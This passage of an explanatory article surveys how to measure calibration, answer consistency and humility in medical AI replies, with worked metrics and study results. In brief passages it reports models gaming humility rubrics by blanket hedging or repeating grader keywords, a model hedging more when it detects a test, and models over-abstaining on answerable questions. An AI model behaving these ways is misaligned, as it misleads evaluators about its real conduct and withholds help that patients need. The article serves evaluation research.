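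Farquhar and colleagues published a well-known version of this method in 2024. *The Confidence Manifold* (2026) describes it as using software to group two replies together if each entails the other. Alkaeed and colleagues used the same two-way test to check their rewordings. This test can be too strict for medical advice. "Avoid ibuprofen and try paracetamol" entails "avoid ibuprofen", but not the reverse, so the software would separate them and overstate the disagreement. Sorting the replies by decision avoids this.

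Grouping answers by clinical category makes a large difference to the entropy of recent models' answers. *A knowledge-guided agentic framework for mitigating patient-context ambiguity in health queries* (2026) tested GPT-5.5, Claude Opus 4.8 and Gemini 3.1 Pro on two diagnosis questions, 500 times each for every prompting method. On a case of viral sore throat, Claude Opus 4.8 worded its diagnosis in 11 different ways under one method, with an entropy of 2.09. All 11 belonged to the same clinical category, so the entropy after grouping was 0.

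On a case of heart disease, each of the three models gave answers that differed in substance. With the basic prompt, the entropy after grouping was between 0.93 and 1.13 for all three. Frontier models can therefore still give substantively different answers to the same prompt, although two questions are too few to show how often this happens.

### Calibration and discrimination on ten answers

A confidence value should pass two tests. Expected calibration error (ECE), which the training experiments used, compares confidence with accuracy in groups of answers. AUROC measures *discrimination*, which is how well confidence ranks right answers above wrong ones. It is the chance that a randomly chosen right answer has higher confidence than a randomly chosen wrong one, with a tie counting as half:

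AUROC = (pairs where the right answer has higher confidence + ½ × tied pairs) / (all pairs of a right and a wrong answer)

Suppose a model answers ten questions with these results.

| Stated confidence | Answers | Right | Accuracy | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 90% | 5 | 4 | 80% | 0.10 |
| 60% | 5 | 2 | 40% | 0.20 |

Each group contains half the answers, so

ECE = 0.5 × 0.10 + 0.5 × 0.20 = 0.15

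The six right answers and four wrong ones make 24 pairs. The right answer has higher confidence in 12 pairs, the two are tied in 10, and the wrong answer has higher confidence in 2. So

AUROC = (12 + 5) / 24 = 0.71

Now suppose the model states 60% every time and gets six of the ten right. Its confidence matches its accuracy, so its ECE is 0. But every pair is tied, so its AUROC is 0.5, the same as chance. A clinician who wanted to double-check the doubtful answers couldn't use the stated confidence to find them.

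A model can also have a perfect AUROC but a poor ECE. If it states 99% for every right answer and 98% for every wrong one, its AUROC is 1 but its ECE is 0.39. This model is more useful than the one that always states 60%, because a tester with an answer key would soon learn to distrust "98%". The Brier score penalises both faults, but the total doesn't show which one a model has.

A tester can often correct poor calibration afterwards, but not poor discrimination. *Calibration and Conformal Prediction for Medical Question Answering in Arabic and English* (Mariya, 2026) tested two open models with 7 billion parameters on 7,743 medical exam questions. Their option probabilities were badly overconfident, with an ECE between 0.242 and 0.486. Rescaling the probabilities with a single temperature removed 82–93% of that error. Such rescaling mostly preserves the ranking of the answers, which was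 mediocre, with an AUROC between 0.579 and 0.734. In the best case, though, Qwen2.5's error rate fell from 43.9% to 9.8% when it answered only the 20% of English questions it was most confident about.

Some models state nearly the same confidence every time. In *Zero-shot multimodal large language models underperform a domain-trained CNN baseline*, Gemini 1.5 Pro, an older model, looked for fractures in 2,298 wrist X-rays and gave a confidence of 90 for 99.4% of them. Its confidence averaged 90.0 both when it was right and when it was wrong.

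### Does the confidence behave like a probability?

Matta, Naphade and Zou (2026) argue in *Rethinking Uncertainty Evaluation in Large Language Models* that calibration is not enough, for two reasons. They prove that a model can have zero calibration error while reporting the same confidence for every answer. Calibration also depends on the mix of questions, so a model can be well calibrated over a whole exam while being overconfident on heart questions and underconfident on skin questions.

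C1 is a proposed set of tests that includes calibration and discrimination. The other tests check whether a model's confidence values could belong to one consistent set of beliefs. The examples here are medical, but the study used general knowledge questions.

| Requirement | Example |
|---|---|
| Confidence in all the possible answers to a question adds up to 1 | 80% for "strain" leaves at most 20% for "clot" |
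| Confidence in a two-step answer is the product of the two steps | 90% that Eliquis is apixaban, times 80% that apixaban blocks factor Xa, makes 72% |
| Supplying the first step does not lower confidence | A model should be at least as sure how apixaban works as how Eliquis works |
| Rewording the question does not change confidence | "What does Eliquis do?" and "What is the effect of Eliquis?" |
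| Rewording the answer does not change confidence | "Muscle strain" and "pulled muscle" |

Most of the results come from one model, Qwen-30B-A3B-Thinking. Matta and colleagues compared three measures of its confidence: the confidence it stated, the probability it gave to "true" when asked to verify its answer, and the agreement among 16 samples. They measured calibration with a variant of expected calibration error (ECE) that squares the gaps between confidence and accuracy before averaging them.

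| | Stated | True-or-false check | Agreement |
|---|---|---|---|
| Calibration error | 0.778 | 0.700 | 0.251 |
| AUROC | 0.559 | 0.596 | 0.825 |
| Average distance of the total from 1 | 5.055 | 4.132 | 0 |

In the last row, the model's stated confidence in different answers to the same question added up to about 6 on average. The model was close to certain of about six answers that could not all be right. Agreement scores can't have this problem because they are shares of samples, which always add up to 1.

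When the researchers supplied the first step of two-step questions, stated confidence fell on only 4.9% of them, while agreement fell on 31.0%. Stated confidence appeared to do better, but it had little room to break the rule because it was nearly always close to 100%.

Matta and colleagues treat the 31% as evidence that the model's beliefs are incoherent, but some of those cases may be coherent. Suppose a model assigns a 95% probability to Eliquis being warfarin and 100% to warfarin blocking vitamin K. It will be about 95% confident in its wrong answer about how Eliquis works. If the tester then tells it that Eliquis is apixaban, its confidence in its answer may reasonably fall to 60%, because it has less information about apixaban. The new fact corrected a mistake, and the drop is consistent with the rules of probability.

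Chance may also explain part of the average difference of 0.163 in agreement between two wordings of the same question. If a model's answers split 60/40 under both wordings, two sets of 16 samples would still differ by about 0.14 on average.

The study also compared Llama 3.1 70B with a version further trained with human feedback. Calibration error on the agreement measure fell from 0.365 to 0.325, but AUROC also fell, from 0.591 to 0.498, which is no better than chance. According to the paper's abstract, this training improves the usefulness measures, which doesn't fit the fall in AUROC. The comparison covers one pair of models and 200 questions per task, so it is only weak evidence that such training can improve calibration while making confidence less informative.

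### What models state about their medical answers

*Benchmarking the Confidence of Large Language Models in Answering Clinical Questions* (Omar, Agbareia and colleagues, 2025) tested 12 models that are now old. GPT-4 reworded each of 655 licensing exam questions from five specialties twice, which brought the total to 1,965 questions. For each question, the models had to divide 100 points of confidence among the four options. These are the results for five of the models.

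| Model | Accuracy | Confidence when right | Confidence when wrong |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 74.0% | 70.5% | 67.4% |
| GPT-4o | 73.8% | 64.4% | 59.0% |
| Llama-3-70B | 63.4% | 59.5% | 53.6% |
| GPT-3.5 | 49.0% | 81.6% | 82.9% |
| Qwen2-7B | 46.0% | 74.4% | 76.4% |

According to the abstract, average confidence differed by only 0.6 to 5.4 percentage points between right and wrong answers. The range in the paper's tables is slightly wider. The gap was 5.9 points for Llama-3-70B, and four models were more confident when wrong, including Qwen2-7B by 1.9 points.

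A small gap in confidence can still distinguish right answers from wrong ones if the values vary little. If GPT-4o had given exactly 64% to every right answer and 59% to every wrong one, its confidence would have separated them perfectly. But its confidence values had a standard deviation of 14 to 16 points, so the values for right and wrong answers overlapped heavily. If each set followed a bell curve, the AUROC would be about 0.60.

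Overconfidence was common among the models, and the weaker ones tended to be more confident. Qwen2-7B's average confidence was 29 points above its accuracy, whereas GPT-4o's was 11 points below.

Newer models look better calibrated. For *Calibration of Self-Reported Confidence and Accuracy of Large Language Models* (2026), Boie, Reis and colleagues asked six models 2,000 MedMCQA questions, 100 in each of 20 specialties, and then asked each model to rate its confidence in its answer from 0 to 100.

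| Model | Accuracy | ECE |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 | 91.1% | 0.063 |
| Gemini 2.5 | 90.4% | 0.094 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 88.6% | 0.060 |
| GPT-5-mini | 88.6% | 0.091 |
| GPT-4o | 85.7% | 0.127 |
| GPT-5-nano | 84.6% | 0.092 |

Averages over all subjects hid large differences. The average ECE was 0.041 for questions about skin and 0.141 for social and preventive medicine, where the models were overconfident.

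Boie and colleagues did not report AUROC, so their figures don't show whether GPT-5's confidence distinguished right answers from wrong ones. Its accuracy varied between specialties with a standard deviation of 4.3 points. If it had stated "91%" for every answer, its average ECE would have been about 0.03, roughly half the reported figure. *Investigating Linear Probe Robustness to Linguistic Register, Medical Specialty, and Corpus Shifts* (2026) mentions 0.05 as the usual cut-off for good calibration. GPT-5 would therefore have counted as well calibrated, even though its stated confidence would have been the same for correct and incorrect answers.

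Small samples also inflate ECE. On 100 questions, a perfectly calibrated model with 90% accuracy would have an average ECE of about 0.02 by chance, and more if its answers were spread over several confidence groups. So the true calibration error for the best results in the table may be even lower than reported.

A model that always states 60% confidence and is right half the time has an ECE of 0.10, but none of its errors are confident ones. An ECE of 0.10 therefore doesn't imply confidently wrong advice in at least one decision in ten, although Boie and colleagues also write that it does.

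The evidence on discrimination in these models is mixed. *Multidimensional evaluation of large language models on the AAP in-service examination* found that higher confidence predicted right answers from both GPT-5 and Claude Sonnet 4 on a US periodontology exam, but Claude's AUROC was only 0.589. *Comparison of GPT-5 and GPT-4o* found that GPT-5's confidence also tracked its accuracy on a Polish gastroenterology exam, and *A comparative study of four large language models in treatment decision-making* found the same for treatment decisions for a hip condition.

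*Evaluation of multiple generative large language models on neurology board-style questions* found no such link for ChatGPT-5 (correlation −0.09). But the p-value of 0.40 implies that the test used only about 100 questions, too few to rule out a modest link. These models all date from 2025 or earlier, so the results may not apply to newer ones.

### Models that return probabilities

Some companies now sell *decision models*, which choose from a list of options and return a probability for each one instead of writing text. *Benchmarking decision models against generative large language models on medical multiple-choice questions* (Freyer, Glauert and colleagues, October 2026) tested 13 of them on the 1,273 MedQA questions. The most accurate, Luna Decisions, got 89.1% right, compared with 96.9% for the best text-writing model, GPT-6.1 Sol.

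The models' probabilities separated right answers from wrong ones fairly well, with an AUROC between 0.766 and 0.901, but similar probabilities could correspond to different accuracy depending on the model. When a model called JEV gave answers a probability of at least 90%, the average probability was 98.2%, and 98.3% of those answers were right. For Solar Decide, the average probability was 97.9%, but only 89.2% of the answers were right. A hospital that accepts every answer above 90% would need to check that rule again whenever it changed models.

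The study also shows that repeatability is a poor measure of whether a model's confidence is deserved. Clef Flash and Decider V1.1 27B each gave the same answer in all three runs of every question, yet Clef Flash had the lowest AUROC of the 13 models and Decider V1.1 27B had the highest.

A model can also repeat an answer but give it a different probability. JEV chose the same option in all three runs on 98% of questions, but gave it exactly the same probability on only 45%. The changes averaged less than 2 percentage points, which would matter mainly near a cut-off. With a cut-off of 90%, for example, an answer that moved from 89% to 91% would go to a doctor for review on one run and straight to the patient on the next.

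### Using disagreement to decide when to abstain

Eryılmaz, Bahn and colleagues (2026), in *Answer Disagreement Detects Unreliable Large Language Model Responses in Medical Question Answering*, tested agreement among repeated answers from seven open models. The study was preregistered but is a preprint that has not been peer reviewed. The researchers ran each question ten times with a plain prompt, calculated the entropy of the answers, and checked how well that entropy predicted errors. They also had the models abstain on the half of the questions with the most disagreement.

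| Questions | AUROC (95% confidence interval) | Gain in accuracy on the answered half |
|---|---|---|
| LongHealth, about long patient records | 0.73 (0.70–0.75) | 10.2 points |
| BioASQ, about biomedical research | 0.69 (0.65–0.72) | 10.3 points |
| PubMedQA, about research abstracts | 0.58 (0.56–0.60) | 4.9 points |
| MIMIC-IV-ED, about where emergency patients went next | 0.56 (0.53–0.58) | 4.3 points |

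All four gains were larger than those from abstaining at random. But abstaining on half of the questions can withhold many correct answers. Suppose a model gets 70% right overall. A gain of 10 points means that it gets 80% right on the half it answers, and would have got 60% right on the half it declines.

Eryılmaz and colleagues also compared this use of the samples with a majority vote, which ignores how much they disagree. Voting on ten samples raised accuracy by only 0.15 points. Prompts that asked for more careful reasoning or checking did not reliably help. In 176 comparisons with the plain prompt, they did significantly better in 52 and significantly worse in 54. For these models, repeated runs were more useful for finding doubtful answers than for improving them.

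The differences between the four sets come from how the models fail. On LongHealth, the samples agreed with one another 94% of the time when the answer was right and 77% when it was wrong. On MIMIC-IV-ED, the figures were 83% and 79%, so disagreement was a weak sign of error. One possible reason is that a patient's record may not be enough to predict where they went next. A model could predict admission on nearly every run for someone the doctors sent home.

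### When every sample is wrong

Sampling can catch an arbitrary error, which happens when a model has no firm answer and gives a plausible one that tends to change from run to run, but a stable error stays the same. If a model gives a particular wrong answer with probability *p*, ten samples will all repeat it with probability *p*¹⁰, which is 0.1% when *p* is 0.5, 11% when it is 0.8, and 60% when it is 0.95. Entropy measures how concentrated the answers are, and a model that has learned outdated advice about apixaban can give answers just as concentrated as those of a model that has learned the current advice.

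Althoubi describes an earlier study by Tan and colleagues in which semantic entropy had an AUROC of 0.88 for errors that varied between samples and 0.46 for errors that all fifteen samples shared. The second figure is low almost by definition, because if every wrong answer has an entropy of zero, no right answer can have a lower one, and the AUROC cannot exceed 0.5. It would be fairer to ask how common these shared errors are.

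*Unanimously Wrong* (Wang, Wang and Yang, 2026) reports how often one small model, Qwen3-8B, was wrong on medical questions when its answers all agreed. The model answered each MedQA question eight times as part of a system that looks up medical texts when the answers disagree. All eight initial answers agreed on 746 questions (59% of the set), and 100 of those unanimous answers (13.4%) were wrong. On a much harder set of expert questions, 79% of the unanimous answers were wrong.

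Wang and colleagues tried to catch these errors with a system that searched for evidence against the unanimous answer, then prompted the model again with that evidence. The model changed 14.0–26.5% of its wrong answers and 3.3–5.5% of its right ones. This difference is useful, but right answers are far more common. At those rates, the model would change about 14 to 27 of the 100 wrong MedQA answers and about 21 to 36 of the 646 right ones.

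Wang and colleagues' full method also checks whether the eight explanations support one another. It answered 55% of the unanimous questions, with an error rate of 9.0%. The method has a statistical guarantee, but they set the limit at an error rate of 15%, which is higher than the 13.4% on MedQA with no abstention.

Reasoning may make the remaining errors harder to detect by sampling. Althoubi compared identical models with reasoning on and off, and in all ten comparisons, two wrong answers to the same question were more likely to match with reasoning on. On MMLU-Pro, a test with ten options per question, the probability of a match rose from 59% to 77% for the 32-billion-parameter model. Reasoning was still worth using because it greatly reduced the number of questions that the models usually got wrong. The tests were not mainly medical, but the result is a reason for caution with frontier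 models that always reason first, since they may make fewer mistakes but repeat a larger share of them.

### Training a model to predict its own accuracy

Training can improve confidence estimates, but it may not help with stable errors. Yax, Palminteri and Oudeyer (2026), in *LLMs Learn different forms of metacognition*, trained ten small open models to predict how well they would do on a multiple-choice question before answering it. The target was the probability that the model gave to the correct option. The researchers compared the predictions with that target and with the model's *output consistency*:

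consistency = 1 − H / log₂ M

where *H* is the entropy of the model's option probabilities and *M* is the number of options. It is 1 if the model always picks the same option and 0 if it spreads its probability evenly. For a stable error, consistency is 1 and the probability of the correct option is 0, so the two measures are as far apart as possible.

Before training, the models' stated estimates had almost no correlation with their accuracy (0.04). After training, the correlation was 0.73 on topics left out of training. The comparison is slightly uneven because the researchers asked the models to state a number before training, but read the prediction from the models' internal activity afterwards.

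On medical questions, the model's predictions of its own accuracy correlated more strongly with its consistency than with its actual accuracy. For Qwen3.5-9B on MedMCQA, the correlations were 0.94 with consistency and 0.81 with accuracy. The model predicted high accuracy on many questions where it consistently chose a wrong option, and it never predicted an accuracy below 25%, the level of guessing. On arithmetic, the pattern was reversed, with correlations of 0.84 with consistency and 0.99 with accuracy.

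Yax and colleagues attribute the difference to how closely the test questions resembled the training questions. The arithmetic problems were all similar, so the model could learn where it tended to fail. The medical test covered specialties missing from the training data, such as ophthalmology. The model had no examples of its own mistakes in those specialties to learn from, and the best clue available was how concentrated its answers were. Across all the question sets, the predictions followed consistency more and accuracy less as the questions became less like the training data.

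The models were small and answered without reasoning, so larger ones may learn more. But the result raises doubts about methods such as RLCR and CALIBER, which also train confidence on questions with known answers. A developer who trains a model's confidence on cardiology questions should test it on specialties not used in training and count how many stable errors it still makes with high confidence.

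## Scoring humility in written medical advice

Chatbots usually answer questions like the one from the man with the sore calf with a few paragraphs of advice, not with probabilities such as "60% strain, 40% clot", so a tester has no stated confidence to compare with the results. The tester can still check whether the reply does what a careful doctor would do when unsure. A good reply might read: "This is probably a muscle strain, but it could be a blood clot, which can be dangerous. Have you had an operation, a long flight or a clot before? Whatever the answer, please get an ultrasound scan today."

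That reply includes an alternative that is still plausible, a request for missing facts, a certainty word that matches the probability, and advice that the man get a test. A tester can score all four, but a model can also fake them.

| Sign of humility | How to score it | How a model could game it |
|---|---|---|
| Names live alternatives | Clinicians list the plausible diagnoses, and the tester counts how many the reply includes and how many others it adds | List every cause of leg pain |
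| Asks for missing facts | Remove an important fact and check whether the reply asks for it | Ask ten questions every time |
| Uses fitting certainty words | Compare words such as "probably" with how often those answers are right | Write "may" in every sentence |
| Refers or abstains when warranted | Clinicians decide in advance which cases need it | End every reply with "see a doctor" |

The tricks in the last column work if the tester uses only cases where humility is the right response. The remedy is to add cases where it isn't. Suppose another man has the same sore calf, but a scan this morning showed a torn muscle and no clot. He doesn't need another scan. The tester can then calculate

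score = (share of cases needing a referral that get one) − (share of cases not needing a referral that get one)

A model that refers 45 of the 50 patients who need a referral and 10 of the 50 who don't scores 0.90 − 0.20 = 0.70. A model that refers everybody or nobody scores 0. The same subtraction works for clarifying questions. For certainty words, the tester can rank the phrases from weak to strong and calculate AUROC, which is 0.5 for a model that writes "may" in every reply.

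Without the subtraction, a large improvement is hard to interpret. Managed Healthcare Executive's *Overcoming the overconfidence problem* (2026) describes BODHI, a framework that encourages models to hedge and ask for context. BODHI raised the rate at which one model asked an appropriate clarifying question from under 8% to 97%, and another's from zero to about 74%. The article does not report how often either model asked a question when none was needed. If the first model also did so in 90% of those cases, its score would be only 0.07. Maximin Lange, one of the developers, cautions that his team has tried BODHI only on written cases.

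The grader also has to check that the reply does what it claims. *A Survey on Rubric-Guided Reinforcement Learning for Language Models* (2026) describes models that learn to repeat the keywords of a marking scheme, such as "I have ensured safety", without doing the reasoning. "I have considered other causes" should therefore score no points unless the reply names those causes.

Another problem is that models may hedge more when a prompt looks like a test. *Do LLMs Know They Are Being Tested?* (2025) found this in GPT-OSS-20B, a small open model from OpenAI. A tester can check for it by sending some cases twice, once in exam style and once as a patient would write them.

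### Naming the alternatives

Doctors call the list of diagnoses that could explain a patient's symptoms a *differential diagnosis*. A longer list isn't necessarily better. In *Evaluation of large language models as a diagnostic aid for complex medical cases*, Ríos-Hoyo, Shan and colleagues (2024) gave 75 difficult hospital cases to GPT-3.5 and GPT-4, which are now old models. GPT-3.5 listed an average of 30 diagnoses per case and GPT-4 about 15, close to the 17 that the hospital's experts discussed. GPT-3.5 had the right diagnosis among its top three in 24% of cases and GPT-4 in 42%, although that difference could be due to chance (p = 0.075).

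A larger and more recent study suggests that models are much better at the final diagnosis than at the differential. In *Large Language Model Performance and Clinical Reasoning Tasks*, Rao, Esmail and colleagues (2026) tested 21 models, including GPT-5, Claude 4.5 Opus and Gemini 3.0 Pro, on 29 cases from the MSD Manual, a medical reference work. They presented each case in stages, from the differential through testing to the final diagnosis and treatment, and asked the models to select every correct option. They ran each case three times per model, and medical students marked the 16,254 responses.

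The models often failed more than 80% of the differential diagnosis questions but failed least on final diagnoses. Rao and colleagues conclude that models "collapse prematurely onto single answers" where clinicians would preserve uncertainty.

The failure rate exaggerates the gap, because a response failed unless it included every correct option and no incorrect one. A model that judges each of eight options correctly 80% of the time gets all eight right only 17% of the time. On the study's accuracy measure, which seems to give partial credit, models scored about 21 points lower on differential questions than on final diagnoses, which is still a clear weakness.

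It is less clear that the weakness is overconfidence, because the failure rate doesn't distinguish a model that named one disease and stopped from a model that included one disease too many. A tester should count omissions and additions separately. Rao and colleagues also left optional reasoning settings off, so the same models might do better in ordinary use.

### Abstaining when a fact is missing

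*Knowing When to Abstain* (Machcha, Yerra and colleagues, 2026) introduces MedAbstain, a medical benchmark of paired cases that can reveal whether a model hedges on everything. It uses 1,007 questions from MedQA and 1,000 from AMBOSS, a private set of clinical questions. GPT-4.1-mini removed the most informative clue from each question. The tested models then answered the complete and incomplete versions, with and without an option to abstain.

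These are some of the results on AMBOSS, with instructions to reason step by step and no worked examples.

| Model | Accuracy, complete questions without the abstain option | Abstained, complete questions | Abstained, clue missing |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4.1 | 82.4% | 0% | 0% |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 56.3% | 1.4% | 3.0% |
| Phi-4 | 54.7% | 2.3% | 7.6% |
| Qwen 2.5 14B | 47.7% | 14.9% | 21.4% |
| Qwen 2.5 7B | 45.9% | 56.4% | 65.9% |

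Qwen 2.5 7B scores only 0.10 by subtraction, although it looks the most humble by the last column alone. Its score is low because it also abstained on more than half of the complete questions. Its accuracy on those questions fell to 24.9% once it could abstain.

Worked examples seemed to help some models. Qwen3-8B abstained on 27% of the incomplete questions with examples and 8% without them. But "abstain" was sometimes the right answer in the examples for incomplete questions and never in those for complete ones, so the model may have copied the examples instead of detecting the missing clue.

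GPT-4.1's abstention rate of zero needs checking. All four OpenAI models have an abstention rate of exactly zero in every AMBOSS setting, and some neighbouring figures look like copying errors. In one setting, for example, GPT-4o has the same accuracy (56.71%) and the same two uncertainty scores on complete and incomplete questions. The prompt also told models that one option was correct and asked for their "best effort", which discourages abstaining.

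Human annotators reviewed 49 incomplete questions that Qwen models had responded to and judged that a clinician would abstain on 38 of them. The models abstained on 5 of those 38 (13%) and on 2 of the other 11 (18%). Machcha and colleagues conclude that the models rarely abstain unnecessarily, but in this sample the models did not abstain more often when it was appropriate. With so few questions, we can conclude little more than that the models usually answered.

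Removing a clue also doesn't make every question unanswerable. GPT-4.1 still chose the right answer on 67% of the incomplete questions when it had no option to abstain. Whether it should have answered them depends on how bad a wrong answer would be.

### Scoring with a confidence threshold

Kalai and colleagues propose putting that judgement into the instructions by telling the model to answer only if it is more than 75% confident, because a mistake loses 3 points. The rule works for any threshold *t* if a right answer earns 1 point, "I don't know" earns 0, and a wrong answer loses t / (1 − t) points. For the man with the sore calf, a model that is 60% sure of a strain should therefore answer "strain" if the threshold is below 60% and "I don't know" if it is higher.

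| Threshold | A wrong answer loses | Average score for "strain" | Better choice |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0% (plain accuracy) | 0 | 0.6 | Guess "strain" |
| 50% | 1 | 0.2 | Answer "strain" |
| 75% | 3 | −0.6 | Abstain |
| 90% | 9 | −3.0 | Abstain |

The 2025 paper lists the penalty at a 75% threshold as 2 points, but its formula gives 3. A penalty of 2 corresponds to a threshold of 67%.

This scheme suits written advice because the model never has to state a probability. The tester asks the same questions at several thresholds and checks whether the model abstains more often as the threshold rises. If its judgement is sound, more than 75% of the answers it gives at the 75% threshold should be right, and more than 90% at the 90% threshold. Kalai and colleagues call this *behavioral calibration*.

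Stating a penalty for wrong answers has mostly failed to make models abstain. Mohamadi, Wang and Li (2025), in *Honesty over Accuracy*, tested 11 models, including Gemini 2.5 Pro, on school maths, MedQA and difficult science questions. They told the models that a wrong answer would lose 1, 5, 25 or 100 points. The models typically abstained less than 1% of the time and gave wrong answers more than 10% of the time. At a penalty of 100, a model should answer only when it is more than 99% sure. A model that answers everything and is wrong 10% of the time averages −9.1 points per question, while one that always abstains scores 0.

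Training with the penalty worked better. Mohamadi and colleagues gave a small model, Qwen3.5-4B, the same rewards during training on maths problems. With a penalty of 10, its wrong answers fell from 11.4% to 2.75%, but it abstained on 34% of the problems, and its right answers fell from about 89% to 63%. They report that a model trained on MedMCQA showed a similar trade-off, and that the trade-off carried over to MedQA. The penalty can also be too high. In an experiment with logic puzzles, a model trained with a penalty of 20 abstained on every puzzle.

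### Who should set the threshold

A single threshold counts all wrong answers as equally bad. If the model's answer is "strain" and the man has a clot, he could die. If the answer is to get a scan and he has a strain, he loses an afternoon and someone else waits longer for the scanner. Suppose clinicians judge the missed clot 50 times as bad as the needless scan.

| Advice | Patient has a clot | Patient has a strain |
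|---|---|---|
| Get a scan today | 0 | −1 |
| Rest at home | −50 | 0 |

If *c* is the probability of a clot, the scan is the better advice when 50*c* > 1 − *c*, or when *c* is above about 2%. A model that is 95% sure of a strain would clear both the 75% and the 90% thresholds and could score well by answering "strain", even though the remaining 5% is more than enough to justify a scan. For decisions like this, the tester should score the advice and its consequences instead of the diagnosis.

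Abstentions also should not all score 0. If the model writes "I can't tell without a scan, so please get one today," the man knows to get help, but if it writes "I can't answer medical questions," he may stay at home with a clot. An abstention that gives no next step should lose points when the patient needed urgent care.

Kalai and colleagues acknowledge that penalties would ideally reflect real harm, but call this impractical because harm depends on the problem, the application and the users. They argue that stating a threshold makes the marking objective, even if the threshold is somewhat arbitrary. In a recorded talk about the paper, one author added that the threshold could change with the context. A fixed set of thresholds is reasonable for a public leaderboard that covers thousands of unrelated questions.

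The objection is much weaker for a hospital that wants to use a model for leg pain, because its problem is narrower. Its emergency doctors know what happens after a missed clot, its managers know how many scans it can do, and its patients suffer the consequences of missed clots and needless scans. These groups should agree on the penalties before anyone sees the results. The company that sells the model shouldn't choose the penalties alone, because it could pick the values that make its product look best. Since reasonable people will still disagree about whether a missed clot is 20 or 100 times as bad as a needless scan, the hospital should also check whether the ranking of models changes across that range.

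### How HealthBench marks uncertainty

HealthBench, which OpenAI released in 2025, scores written replies to health conversations against a list of criteria. Each criterion is worth between −10 and +10 points, and a grader decides whether the reply meets it. Some criteria directly concern humility, including those on hedging, seeking context and emergency referrals.

Physicians also labelled some of the conversations as having *reducible* uncertainty (a fact is missing or the wording is ambiguous), *irreducible* uncertainty (medical knowledge is unsettled) or none. The conversations with no uncertainty are especially useful because a model that hedges everything should do badly on them.

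Marking each criterion as met or unmet is still imprecise. "A clot is very unlikely" and "a clot is quite likely" both meet a criterion that only requires a reply to mention the possibility of a clot, although only the second fits a 40% chance.

Physicians also disagree about whether replies meet the criteria. Borgohain and Mariathas (2026), in *Decomposing Physician Disagreement in HealthBench*, analysed 60,896 marks by 186 physicians on 29,511 cases, where a case is one reply judged on one criterion. The physicians disagreed on 22.5% of the cases. Because they marked 77% of all criteria as met, two physicians marking at random at that rate would disagree only 35% of the time. This gives a kappa of about 0.36, where 1 would be perfect agreement.

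Physicians disagreed on 19.2% of the cases about hedging, 25.8% of those about emergency referrals and 30.0% of those about seeking context. The rate of disagreement also varied with the kind of uncertainty in the conversation.

| Uncertainty in the conversation | Physicians disagreed |
|---|---|
| None | 13.2% |
| Irreducible only | 13.4% |
| Any reducible | 28.0% |

So disagreement was higher when information was missing, but whether the medicine was settled made almost no difference. Borgohain and Mariathas infer that filling gaps in the test conversations could reduce disagreement. But some of the effect may come from the criteria. If the criteria on seeking context apply mainly to conversations with missing facts, disagreement would be higher there anyway.

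Either way, the labels explain only about 3.4% of the variation in disagreement, and differences between criteria explain 4–7%. The physicians' specialties and the wording of the replies also explain little. Most of the disagreement remains unexplained. Some of it may be inconsistency within a single physician, but that can't be measured because no physician marked the same case twice.

In Borgohain and Mariathas's main result, 81.8% of the variation in the marks is a "case-level residual", meaning that neither the physician nor the criterion explains it. This residual includes real differences between good and bad replies, so it is not the share of variation that comes from disagreement. Two physicians disagree 22% of the time, so disagreement accounts for about 61% of the total variation.

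The finding on unsettled medicine bears on Charlie's objection that medicine lacks good answers to most questions. These physicians were judging whether a reply met a criterion, not choosing a treatment. They could disagree about the treatment and still agree that a good reply should mention the doubt. If so, testers can score humility even on questions that have no agreed answer.

### When physicians split 55/45

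Suppose a healthy 78-year-old man with no history of heart disease asks whether he should start taking a statin to prevent a heart attack. In this invented example, 55% of physicians would recommend starting and 45% wouldn't. Three models have learned about this split.

The majority model always answers "start". The sampling model answers "start" in 55% of runs and "don't start" in 45%. The explaining model always replies that doctors are divided, with slightly more in favour. It adds that trials have included few people of his age, and that the choice depends on his other illnesses and on how he feels about taking a daily tablet for a benefit that may not appear for years.

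| Model | Two runs agree | Matches a randomly chosen physician | One reply reveals the split |
|---|---|---|---|
| Majority | 100% | 55% | No |
| Sampling | 50.5% | 50.5% | No |
| Explaining | 100% | Gives no single recommendation | Yes |

As in the calf example, a consistency score can't distinguish the majority model from the explaining one. Scoring a single recommendation against the physicians' votes favours the majority model and may count the explaining model as having failed to answer. Comparing the spread of answers over many runs with the spread among physicians gives the sampling model a perfect score.

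The sampling model's perfect match is no use to the man, because he sees one answer. "Start" looks the same whether physicians split 55/45 or 95/5. Even if he knew exactly how the model worked, he would learn very little. Suppose he begins by thinking that those two splits are equally likely. After he reads "start", the probability of the 95/5 split should rise to

0.95 / (0.95 + 0.55) = 63%

The model's most common answer has made him more inclined to believe in a consensus that doesn't exist. He would have to ask about 95 times to estimate the split to within 10 percentage points.

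Sampling also treats identical patients differently, which is Omar's worry. But unlike the majority model, it still gives some patients the option that nearly half of physicians prefer. If millions of patients asked the majority model, all of them would hear "start". In ValuePrism, most models behaved more like the majority model, usually repeating one recommendation. The explaining model avoids both problems, because patients can still make different choices, but for their own reasons instead of by chance.

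A tester can score the explaining model's reply on whether it reports the disagreement, describes both options fairly, and names what should decide between them. The reply should also not present the split as the patient's odds. If 55% of physicians would prescribe a statin, that doesn't mean the statin has a 55% chance of helping the patient. The test should include settled questions, such as whether to take ibuprofen with apixaban, because a model could otherwise earn these points by claiming that doctors disagree about everything.

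Finding the contested questions takes more physicians than most benchmarks use. In the HealthBench data, 94.1% of cases had exactly two graders. Two physicians would agree about half the time even when the profession splits 55/45 on a question, and would disagree about 10% of the time even when it splits 95/5. With 20 physicians, a tester could fairly reliably tell a 55/45 split from a 95/5 split, but not from a 70/30 split.

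## Running the whole test and judging a model by it

Suppose a hospital wants to choose between two models for answering patients' questions. Its tester plans to ask 200 questions in five wordings each and run every wording ten times, which gives 10,000 answers per model. Software can collect the answers in a day or so, but the preparation takes much longer because clinicians have to do most of it.

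### The steps and their costs

1. Choose questions that resemble real use.
2. Ask physicians which questions are settled and which are disputed.
3. Write four rewordings of each question and check them.
4. Run every wording ten times with the same settings, and record the model's version and the date.
5. Ask the model how confident it is in each answer.
6. Reduce each reply to a decision and score it.
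7. Report each kind of question separately, with margins of error.

The estimates below assume a clinician needs ten minutes to choose a question and find the guidance behind it, and two minutes for any other judgement.

| Step | Model calls | Clinician hours |
|---|---|---|
| Choose 200 questions | 0 | 33 |
| Separate settled from disputed | 0 | 73 |
| Write and check 800 rewordings | 910 | 27 |
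| Run the questions | 10,000 | 0 |
| Ask for confidence | 10,000 | 0 |
| Sort the replies and check a sample | 10,000 | 13 |
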